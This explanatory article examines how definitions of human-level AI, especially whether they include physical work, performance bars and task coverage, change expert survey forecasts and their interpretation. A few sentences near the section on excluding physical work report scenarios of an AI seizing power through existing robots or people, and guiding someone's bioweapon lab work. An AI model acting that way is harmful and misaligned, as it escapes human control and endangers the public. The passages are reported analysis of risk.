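# How definitions of human-level AI, with and without physical work, change forecasts and survey answers

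## What a forecast of human-level AI states

Human-level AI means, roughly, a machine that can do whatever a person can do. Researchers survey AI scientists about when it will arrive, and forecasting websites ask their users similar questions. The answers depend a great deal on what the question describes. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2042 for every task, but not until 2098 for every occupation. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, and Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site, then reported both dates.

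The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) calls its goal about tasks "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and its goal about occupations "full automation of labor" (FAOL). The forecasts for the two are 56 years apart, which needs explaining because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. A similar gap appeared in the 2023 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists several possible explanations. One is that people may picture manual work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Checking this explanation first requires understanding how a forecast year such as 2042 is produced. The year depends on a probability curve, how the question was asked, how the answers were averaged, and a definition with several parts.

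### A probability for each year

A forecast of human-level AI gives the probability that it will have arrived by each year, such as 2030 or 2040. On a chart, these probabilities form a line that never falls, since anything that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040. Statisticians call this line a cumulative distribution function. The median year is the year in which it crosses 50%.

For example, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI (artificial general intelligence, a label with no agreed definition) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median year is 2034, but quoting only that year leaves out the 25% chances he gives to AGI arriving by 2027 and to it arriving after 2045.

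These curves tend to have a long tail into the future. The group's curve for HLMI in the 2023 survey reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reads two more points off the same curve, 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. He recommends quoting two such points instead of the median year. Two forecasts with the same median year can give very different probabilities for the next five years, which may be the period a planner cares about. A forecaster who puts more than 50% on "never" has no median year.

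### One person's curve and a group's curve

Each survey respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three points. They then took the plain average of everyone's probabilities for each year. The published median year is when this averaged curve crosses 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three, and Adamczewski found that some individual fits reflected only two of the points. The group result barely changed when he used curves that match all three.

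The choice of average matters more. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. A reader who sees only "35%" will not guess that two of the three people think the event very unlikely. In the 2023 data, Adamczewski found that the median is below the mean in the early years and above it later for HLMI, FAOL and the four individual occupations he plotted.

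A group's curve also mixes each person's own uncertainty with disagreement between people. A value of 50% could mean that everyone said 50%, or that half said 0% and half said 100%. The answers about occupations were fairly close to the second case. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near certainty. After pooling the answers on tasks and occupations, he puts the median expert's probability at 20% by 2048, with the middle half of respondents ranging from 1% to 60%. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues draw around their averaged curve shows how precisely a sample of this size estimates the average, not how much respondents agree.

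### Two ways of asking

Researchers can ask when an event will reach a given probability or how likely it is to happen by a given year, and ESPAI does both. A random half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the event to reach a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the probability that it will happen by each of three dates, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. In principle the two methods should give the same forecast, because both pick points off the same curve of probability over time.

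It matters a lot. These are the middle answers on HLMI in 2023, from Adamczewski's tables of the raw responses:

| Respondents who named years | Respondents who named probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance: 5 years away | In 10 years: 10% |
| 50% chance: 20 years away | In 20 years: 30% |
| 90% chance: 50 years away | In 40 years: 50% |

People who were asked to name years put even odds of human-level AI 20 years away, while people who were asked to name probabilities put them 40 years away. Grace and colleagues report a similar gap in the averaged curves, which reach even odds after 17 and 34 years, or in 2040 and 2057 counting from 2023. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced later forecasts from people who named probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight, and their headline year of 2047 falls between the two results.

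(The 17 years and the 20 years come from the same people. One is where their averaged curve crosses 50%, the other is the answer of the middle respondent, and writers call both of them "the median".)

### The parts of a definition

The phrase "human-level" is ambiguous in many ways. AI Impacts (2014) asks, for instance, whether a machine that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year would qualify. A usable definition must address at least seven questions, which the table lists alongside the HLMI wording and Alexander's definition of AGI.

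| Part | Question | HLMI in ESPAI | AGI in *My AI Opinions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical clause | Do tasks that need physical manipulation count? | No mention, though "every task" would cover them | Knowledge work only |
| Performance bar | Which human standard must the AI match or beat? | Better than human workers | Able to do the job |
| Coverage | On what share of tasks or occupations? | Every task, apart from those where being human is itself an advantage | 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
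| Cost | At what price? | More cheaply than human workers | No mention |
| Autonomy | With how much human help? | None ("unaided machines") | No mention |
| Feasibility or adoption | Must people actually use it? | Feasibility | Feasibility, with a separate forecast for adoption |
| Resolution | Who decides whether it has happened, and how? | No mention | No mention |

Small choices in any row can change which event is being forecast. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser while giving slightly worse, much cheaper haircuts. Those machines would fail a performance bar of "better and more cheaply", even though no hairdresser has any work left. If coverage must include every job, a few diners who insist on human waiters can keep the definition from being met, for a reason that hardly matters to anyone. ESPAI therefore tells respondents to ignore cases where being human is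 an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury. The right cost clause depends on what the forecast is for. AI Impacts thinks human-level AI at any price is relevant to how people will react to it, and human-level AI at a human price is relevant to the labor market.

Readers most easily confuse feasibility with adoption. Both ESPAI questions tell respondents to think of feasibility, which the survey defines for its narrower tasks as one of the best-resourced laboratories being able to build the system in less than a year if it chose to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, wrongly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misread the question in the same way. This mistake could shift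 a forecast by a decade or more. Alexander gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it could do 90% of them.

The event being forecast includes how the question will be resolved. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, asked its members what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. The panel's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The institute restored the question's wording after criticism, as a comment under the forum post *Introducing LEAP* records. A forecast of the panel's answers is different from a probability of rapid progress, since someone can be sure that a quarter of their colleagues will pick a scenario while personally giving it almost no chance.

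### When one definition contains another

Some pairs of definitions stand in a logical relation that limits what a forecaster can consistently say about them. Suppose that any AI that meets definition A must also meet definition B. Then every possible future in which AI meets A by 2040 is also one in which it meets B by 2040, so A cannot be the more probable of the two. For every year *t*:

P(A by *t*) ≤ P(B by *t*)

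It follows that the median year for A cannot be earlier than the median year for B. With invented numbers:

- B, all work that people do at a computer: 40% by 2040
- A, all of that work and all physical work too: 25% by 2040

The figure for A could be anything from 0% to 40%, but 55% would be a contradiction. The 15-point difference is the chance that by 2040 AI has mastered computer work but not physical work. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey applies the same reasoning to periods of time. If the chance of human extinction from AI within 100 years is 5%, the chance over all time is at least 5%.

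Changing one word in a definition can change how probable the event it describes is. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, paraphrases HLMI as AI that does every task better *or* more cheaply than humans. The survey's definition requires better *and* more cheaply. Any AI that meets the survey's definition also meets the paraphrase, so the paraphrased event is at least as probable by any given year, and perhaps much more probable.

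Often neither definition contains the other. The AGI question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, includes general robotic abilities but, as 80,000 Hours points out, doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects. One AI could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs, while another could do those jobs but fail the robotics requirement, so logic alone can't determine which definition will be met first. When the rule does apply, it gives the direction of the difference between two forecasts but not its size. It also holds for a group's mean or median curve if everyone in the group answers both questions consistently.

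Machines that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation, so under this rule ESPAI respondents should give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI by any year. They instead put FAOL decades later. Grace and colleagues note that the relation between tasks and occupations is open to debate, which slightly weakens the inference. If the inference holds, either the answers are inconsistent or respondents had different events in mind when they read the two questions.

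### Why two studies give different years

The studies sometimes cover different events. Sarma and colleagues use "AGI" mainly for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, Alexander uses it for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and Metaculus also includes robotics. Three people could therefore give different years for these events without disagreeing about anything.

Survey answers can change with the wording of a question even when the event is the same, which is usually called a framing effect. A clear example is the 17-year gap between answers from people asked to name years and those asked to name probabilities, which no view about AI explains.

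Sometimes the respondents also differ. 80,000 Hours compares groups that forecast AGI under the Metaculus definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting political events, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a closer interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Part of that difference is probably due to timing, since ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts. ESPAI's median year for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between its 2022 and 2023 rounds, although the definition stayed the same. Comparisons between studies therefore need to account for when each forecast was made as well as who made it.

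Good survey design can separate these causes. AI Impacts assigns versions of a question at random, so differences between respondents cannot explain a large gap between versions. LEAP instead compares different groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a wave in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public all predicted AGI timelines. Even the most careful definitions will not remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

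It is harder to tell whether two questions describe different events or the same event in different words, because that depends on what respondents picture as well as on what the researcher wrote. Random assignment rules out differences between the groups of respondents as the explanation for the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but it cannot show whether someone who reads "every task" is thinking of an electrician's work as well as an accountant's.

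## What it means to include or exclude physical work

A survey designer who wants an electrician's work to count has to specify what a machine must be able to do before it qualifies. Writers on AI usually discuss this under the name "embodiment", but they use the word for at least five different requirements:

- Having a body: the AI has a machine of its own, with sensors and limbs.
- Manipulating objects: it can grip, lift, cut and fasten things as well as a person can.
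- Operating existing robots: it can run machines that people have already built, by sending them commands from a computer.
- Understanding the physical world: it can predict what will happen when someone heats a flask or overloads a shelf.
- Having enough robots: machines that can do the work are cheap and numerous enough to replace the people who do it now.

LifeArchitect.ai keeps a running estimate of progress, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, under a definition that requires a body. Its tests include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture, which require skill at manipulating objects. In *A call for embodied AI* (2024), a fully embodied agent is one that grasps cause and effect in its environment, which may be digital. *Embodiment: Does a laptop have a body?* (2009) argues that embodiment doesn't depend on hardware, and that a program on an ordinary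 computer can overcome the lack of a body if it makes realistic assumptions about its environment and adapts to its experience. An AI could be embodied in this sense without being able to do physical work, even something as simple as picking up a cup.

An AI can also have the skills for physical work without having a body. *Embodiment is Indispensable for AGI*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the most ambitious version of AGI without embodiment. This system would learn from images and text, never from robots, and could then control any robot at least as well as a person operating it remotely.

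Having enough robots depends on factories and prices as well as on AI. ESPAI's wording covers price, since a robot that costs more than an electrician would fail the test of "better and more cheaply". It doesn't require thousands of robots to have been built, because the survey is about feasibility.

### Four hard cases

A surgeon, a truck driver, a nurse and a chemist who directs technicians by video all deal with the physical world, but an AI would need different things to do each job.

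| Requirement | Surgeon | Truck driver | Nurse | Chemist on video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a body | Not where the hospital has a surgical robot | No, the truck serves as one | Yes, or a robot to control | No |
| Manipulating objects | Yes | Not for driving, but for securing loads and fitting snow chains | Yes | No, the technicians do it |
| Operating existing robots | Enough for some operations | Enough for the driving, if the truck has electronic controls | Little help so far | Not needed |
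| Understanding the physical world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Having enough robots | Needed to replace the profession | Needed to replace the profession | Needed to replace the profession | Not needed |

Surgeons already do some operations from a console, where their hand movements control a robot's instruments. An AI that took over the console would need a surgeon's skill but no body of its own. It could not operate on patients in a hospital without such a robot. A definition that covers only what an AI can do with existing robots would therefore include only part of surgery.

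Driving a truck is physical work that involves almost no manipulation, since a computer can steer and brake directly. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives self-driving cars as an example of robots that an AI could take over. A survey that excludes "tasks needing physical manipulation" might therefore include driving a truck but exclude loading it, and respondents would have to guess which tasks count.

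Turning a patient or finding a vein takes hands at the bedside, and nurses have no equivalent of a console or truck that an AI could operate instead. An AI on a tablet could still write up the notes.

The chemist works entirely on a screen, but the experiment still needs technicians to carry it out by hand. The same problem appears in the LessWrong post's question of whether an AI that manages chefs while people do the cooking is AGI. Under ESPAI's wording, an AI that directed the experiment could get credit for directing it but not for carrying it out, because the survey requires "unaided machines".

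### Excluding tasks or excluding occupations

Some definitions leave out physical tasks. Others, including LEAP's definition of AGI, leave out occupations that are mainly physical. These sound like the same exclusion, but they cover different work. Suppose that research chemists and nurses each work 100 hours, divided as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Work | If physical tasks are out | If mainly physical occupations are out |
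|---|---|---|
| Chemists' desk work, 70 hours | Counts | Counts |
| Chemists' bench work, 30 hours | Does not count | Counts |
| Nurses' records and advice, 30 hours | Counts | Does not count |
| Nurses' hands-on care, 70 hours | Does not count | Does not count |

Both definitions count 100 of the 200 hours, but only the one about occupations includes physical work. An AI with no access to robots could meet the definition about tasks and fail the one about occupations, because it couldn't do the bench work. An AI with excellent laboratory robots could do everything the chemists do but fail the definition about tasks because it gives patients bad advice. Neither definition contains the other, so AI could meet either one first. Some respondents will assume that only the desk part of a chemist's job counts, which makes the definition about occupations easier to meet than the one about tasks.

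Radiology shows how much an occupation can include beyond its best-known task. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher and early OpenAI member Andrej Karpathy recalls a prediction that radiologists would lose their jobs to AI. Computer vision became very good at reading scans, but the number of radiologists kept growing. He attributes this to the rest of the job, such as dealing with patients.

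He also expects society to regroup tasks into different jobs as machines take over some of the tasks. If laboratories gave all bench work to technicians, "research chemist" would become an entirely non-physical occupation without any change in what AI can do. A forecast that runs to 2050 therefore needs a fixed list of occupations, or at least a date for the list.

### How physical work dropped out of the definitions

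Early descriptions of human-level AI included physical work as a matter of course. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected machines that could maintain a car and get into a fight as well as read Shakespeare, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

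Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term "artificial general intelligence", used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, quotes his definition in its briefing *AGI*. The definition covers AI that rivals the human brain and is usable in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need "a human intelligence". That could mean doing the work of factory workers and soldiers, or only the thinking behind it. LifeArchitect.ai records that Gubrud declared in March 2026 that we had achieved AGI, which suggests he doesn't think his definition requires robots that can replace infantry.

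Physical tests were still in use after 1997. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews AGI definitions and describes two such tests. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the coffee test, which requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. AGI researchers included the coffee test in their definitions as late as 2022.

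The AI companies' definitions put less weight on physical work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without mentioning physical work. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale that grades systems on how well they do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It treats physical ability as something that makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite for AGI. METR uses "AGI" for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that last for months.

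Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do while working remotely. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, direct experiments and give people instructions. In theory, it could also design robots for its own use. This definition requires two of the five kinds of embodiment: understanding the physical world and operating existing robots. It is unclear how well the AI must operate those robots, and therefore whether it must be able to take over the surgeon's console.

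Machines kept struggling to handle objects long after they had mastered difficult calculations, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that she thinks the common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it was obvious that this difficulty would continue. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

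Her account is one researcher's recollection, but Patel gives the same reason for his own choice. CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI definition* quotes him using two definitions. His "ultimate" one is AI that can do about 98% of jobs as well, as fast and as cheaply as a human. For near-term debates he prefers AI that can automate 95% of white-collar work, because there is a clear path to it and robotics is slower. Definitions haven't steadily moved away from physical work, though, since the Turing test of 1950 already required only that a machine pass as human in conversation.

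By 2026, people were using "AGI" even more loosely. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that OpenAI described AGI as imminent or perhaps already here when it released its Astra model that September. He writes that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions. Meanwhile, robotics researchers have coined separate terms for the physical part. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out five levels for robots, modeled on the levels of autonomous driving. *Physical AI* (2026) sets the goal of "Physical AGI", which must work across different tasks, places and robot bodies and learn new skills without a redesign for each task. A household robot that did every chore perfectly but couldn't transfer its skill to another body would not qualify.

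### What AGI researchers expected in 2009

In March 2009 Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers. They asked about the embodiment of the first AGIs, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) lists the options as physical, virtual and minimal. A virtual body is simulated in a computer-generated world. Ben Goertzel's *Post-Embodied AI* describes such worlds as poorer in sensation and action than the real world but much easier to work with. An AI with minimal embodiment would run on a computer and communicate by voice or text.

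*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that a few survey respondents were very optimistic about robotics as the path to AGI in the fairly near term, while the rest thought robotics was probably unnecessary. One respondent predicted that within thirty years computers would do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers and scientists for pennies an hour. The same respondent thought AGI would then probably make capable robots cheaper, which would reduce the value of physical labor.

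This is weak evidence about what experts in general believed. The sample was tiny, six of the respondents were PhD students, and AI Impacts suspects that people who attend an AGI conference are unusually optimistic about timing. The respondents were also describing how someone would build the first AGI. A person can think that building AGI doesn't require robots and still think that AGI should be able to do a plumber's job.

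Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, asked experts when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, matching a third-grade student, doing Nobel-quality science and exceeding human intelligence. None of the milestones mentions physical work. The paper concludes that most of the experts expected human-level AI within decades, and the median year for the Turing test was 2040. These results don't forecast when machines will be able to do physical work such as wiring a house.

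### The case for including physical work

Karpathy says that when OpenAI started, AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at human performance or better, and he has kept to that definition. He complains that the first thing people do is take out the physical work, which he calls "a pretty major concession". The definition he remembers is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires "most" work rather than "any" task. Simon and Minsky support his view that the older meaning included physical work, while Gubrud's wording is ambiguous. But nobody has to keep using a term's original meaning. If a forecaster wants to know when software engineers will lose their jobs, a definition from 1965 that includes car maintenance gives the wrong date.

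A definition of human-level AI that covers only remote work leaves out more than half of the US economy, as measured by wages. *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimates, from survey data on what each occupation involves, that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs pay 46% of all wages. The remaining jobs aren't all physical, since some need a person on site for other reasons, such as serving the public. Karpathy guesses that only 10% to 20% of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home, which is probably too low, though he adds that he doesn't know the numbers. If wages are a fair measure of value, an AI that could do every remote job and nothing else would narrowly fail OpenAI's test of "most economically valuable work". Its arrival would still be an enormous event, since even the smaller share Karpathy guesses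 is, as he points out, worth a few trillion dollars in the US.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the exclusion on different grounds. They say DeepMind doesn't explain its choice, which they find mysterious because physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than mental ones. In their view, ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgment that influences which systems people build. *Levels of AGI* states that physical ability adds generality but isn't a prerequisite, which restates the choice more than it justifies it. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that including physical work is a value judgment too, so their objection is a good reason to explain either choice.

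The last argument for including physical work is that intelligence needs a body. Kremelberg (2019), in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, reviews neuroscience findings on how the body helps people develop language and other advanced thinking, and concludes that AGI will also need a physical body. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) adds that a system that can explore and act on its surroundings will pursue its own goals and adapt better to the unexpected.

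A reader of the LifeArchitect.ai page cited Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence didn't depend on being able to move. The page's reply is that Hawking had the full use of his body for about two decades first, and that the major IQ tests for children include handling blocks and toys. The first point is fair about Hawking, but it concerns how humans develop. Karpathy thinks animals are a poor guide to AI because evolution built so much into them, while language models learn by imitating text people have put on the internet. There is some evidence that the two kinds of mind are organized differently. People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, tells Musser that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

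Even if Kremelberg is right, the definition need not include physical tasks. Suppose an AI can't become an expert lawyer without first having a body. The definition "AI that does all legal work" would then be harder to meet than it looks, and forecasters should give it a later date without adding physical tasks to it. *Levels of AGI* takes roughly this position. It allows that some cognitive tasks may require knowledge that only a body can provide, but leaves physical tasks out of its definition.

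### The case for excluding physical work

Many of the events that people want to forecast could happen before robots can do a nurse's job. The main example is the automation of AI research, which is mostly done at a computer. METR expects that AI systems may automate much of this research before they reach AGI, which would speed up later developments. Amodei thinks the process has begun. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was writing much of the code at Anthropic and might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help. If he is right, a forecast of when robots can work as electricians would give the date of a late consequence of automated AI research, rather than of the automation itself. METR also suggests that AI researchers might solve robotics along the way.

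This argument is weaker if research depends heavily on physical work that other people do, such as building data centers and making chips. Amodei acknowledges in his definition that the physical world may limit how fast a powerful AI can work, even though it thinks 10 to 100 times faster than a person. How much physical work would slow research is an empirical question, and excluding that work from a definition doesn't answer it.

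Many of the risks don't require robots. METR's list of risks includes cyberattacks, manipulation of public opinion, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Amodei responds to the objection that an AI without a body couldn't seize power. He says it could take over existing robots or build new ones, and that it might not need any because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

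But this reply depends on people to do the physical work. A cyberattack needs only a computer, but a biological weapon needs someone to grow the pathogen, and in METR's scenario the AI guides that person's laboratory work. That puts the AI in the same position as the chemist on video. A definition for forecasting these risks can leave out robots, but it should include the ability to direct people who do physical work. The phrase "non-physical tasks" doesn't clearly cover that ability.

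Another argument is that a definition should track what people are most worried about. In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, Miessler accepts that Karpathy's definition is good for computer science, but he prefers to define AGI by the replacement of human knowledge workers because that is the change he fears. This is a sensible choice for an office worker, but an electrician deciding whether to train an apprentice would learn very little from it.

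## How good the AI must be, and at how much

Leaving out physical work makes a definition of human-level AI easier to meet. Requiring lower performance or fewer tasks does too, and either change may move a forecast more than leaving out physical work does. Surveys from 2009 to 2022 differed widely in the performance and range of tasks they required, which gives some idea of how much each matters. Nearly all of their forecasts predate ChatGPT.

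### Three definitions that never mention physical work

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 about "human tasks", meaning every task that people are currently paid to do. Their questions covered AI that does 50%, 90% or 99% of these tasks at least as well as a typical human. In late 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked when machines will collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task". (The first and last of these surveys abbreviate their goal to HLMI, but neither means the HLMI of ESPAI.)

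A "typical human" is a strange standard for professional work, because a typical human can't do surgery, for example. Respondents presumably pictured a typical surgeon, in which case the three performance bars are close together. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the machine with people who are paid to do the task. One expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey couldn't say what a typical human was and needed some persuading to answer.

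Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. The choice affects how much physical work counts. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do only 37% of US jobs entirely from home, so an AI limited to remote work would fall short if "most" refers to workers. If it refers to professions, the answer depends on how finely someone divides office work into professions.

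The other two definitions clearly include physical work, though not explicitly. The 2018 survey counts tasks that people are paid to do, which include wiring houses. Zhang and colleagues count the tasks in O*NET, a database of what US occupations involve, which covers electricians and nurses. They exclude only tasks that law or culture reserves for humans.

How much physical work a machine must do under such a definition depends on the coverage. Suppose an AI can do every non-physical task. If *p* is the physical share of all tasks and *c* is the required coverage, the AI must also do at least this share of the physical tasks:

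1 − (1 − *c*) / *p*

A negative result means that it needn't do any. None of the surveys gave respondents a value for *p*, so the table tries three.

| Physical share of all tasks | Coverage 50% | Coverage 90% | Coverage 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 50% | 95% |
| 40% | none | 75% | 98% |
| 60% | 17% | 83% | 98% |

An AI might qualify at 50% coverage without doing any physical work, but at 99% it has to do nearly all of it, whatever the value of *p*. A survey that varies only the coverage therefore can't separate the effect of higher coverage from the effect of including more physical work.

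### Five forecasts from the same people

The 2018 survey is the best evidence on coverage because the same people forecast every share. Gruetzemacher and colleagues received 164 complete responses. They asked about separate AI systems that do the tasks between them, and for the higher shares they also asked about a single system that can do them all. These are the median answers, in years from 2018:

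| What AI can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, separate systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 2028 |
| 90% of tasks, separate systems | 10 | 25 | 50 | 2043 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 2050 or 2051 |
| 99% of tasks, separate systems | 25 | 50 | 99 | 2068 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 2068 |

Raising the requirement from half of all tasks to 99% added 40 years to the forecast, 25 of them between 90% and 99%. Requiring a single system to do the tasks made less difference. It shifted the forecast by 7.5 years at 90% and not at all at 99%, although the group's combined curves put the 99% forecasts with and without this requirement about six years apart.

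The survey presented the shares in rising order, which may have exaggerated the differences. Someone who has just answered "25 years" for 90% of tasks may feel that the answer for 99% should be noticeably higher. On the other hand, 15 people indicated that AI would never do 99% of tasks, while only five indicated this for 50%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues appear to have left such answers out of their calculations, which would make the 2068 dates a little too early.

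Ignoring the share of tasks the AI must be able to do can reverse a comparison between surveys. The 2060 forecast from Zhang and colleagues requires just over 90% of tasks, and the closest match in the 2018 survey is 2043, which is 17 years earlier. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) instead lists 2068 as the 2018 survey's date for human-level machine intelligence, next to Zhang and colleagues' 2060. Because 2068 is the date for 99% of tasks, the 2018 respondents appear to expect human-level AI eight years later than Zhang's respondents do.

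Much of that difference may come from how the surveys asked the question. Everyone in 2018 named years, while some of the 2019 respondents named probabilities, which tends to produce later dates. In Zhang and colleagues' data, naming years shortened forecasts by about 43%. They report 57%, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale. They warn that none of the significant results in this analysis would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

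### Raising the performance bar

None of these surveys randomly assigned respondents to questions that differed only in the performance bar. The closest comparison comes from a follow-up question in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which keeps the coverage at "most professions" but raises the bar from a typical human to a level that greatly surpasses every human. Respondents assumed that machines had already met the lower bar and estimated how likely they were to meet the higher one. The median answers were 10% within 2 years and 75% within 30 years. A straight line between them reaches 50% after about 19 years.

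Participants in AGI conferences gave a median probability of 90% that AI would reach the higher bar within 30 years, while some of the most-cited authors in AI gave 50%. Part of the disagreement is presumably about whether AI that matches people would quickly improve itself. Someone who thinks it would will expect little time between the two bars, so there's no fixed number of years to add when a definition requires more skill.

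The 2009 survey of 21 AGI researchers also gives dates for several levels of ability. Müller and Bostrom list its median years as 2030 for passing third-grade exams and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. That 15-year gap is oddly short compared with the 25 years that the 2018 respondents put between machines doing 90% and 99% of ordinary paid tasks. The samples are too different for a direct comparison, but the AGI researchers do seem to have expected machines to improve quickly once they had reached a child's level.

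*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes a poll that set an even stricter standard. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when AI would be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, about two thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". The poll offered only four answers, so we can't tell from it how many years the stricter standard added.

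### One survey with two definitions

The 2019 survey looks like a good test of wording because it used two definitions. The 289 newly contacted researchers forecast the 90% definition. Another 49 had already answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the subject of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and Zhang and colleagues gave them its original wording, the ESPAI definition of HLMI, so that their answers would be comparable over time. (AI Impacts describes its question as much like Müller and Bostrom's with a refined definition, though the refinement replaced "most" professions with "every" task.)

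| Respondents | Median year in 2016 | Median year in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample in each year | 2058, original wording | 2060, 90% wording |
| The 49 who answered both times | 2062, original wording | 2076, original wording |

In 2019 the harder definition produced a date 16 years later, 2076 compared with 2060. It can't logically produce an earlier date, since machines that do every task also do 90% of them. But the 49 people had changed their own forecast by 14 years when the wording stayed the same, and their first forecast was already four years later than that of the full 2016 sample, so very little of the 16-year difference can safely be attributed to the definition.

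The 14-year shift is doubtful because it isn't statistically significant and the two halves of the panel moved in opposite directions. Among the 22 people who gave probabilities, the median chance of success within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, which implies a later date. Among the 27 who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which implies an earlier one.

Between the full samples, the date moved only from 2058 to 2060. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that expert opinion was stable, but the second group was forecasting an easier event. If opinion had stayed the same and respondents had paid attention to the wording, the date should have moved earlier. Greater optimism, which respondents did show about 13 of 18 narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, should have moved it earlier still. The coverage and cost clauses may have had little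 influence on the answers, or the new sample may have been more pessimistic about the long run, which hid the effect. Randomly assigning the two wordings to the new respondents would have shown which explanation was right.

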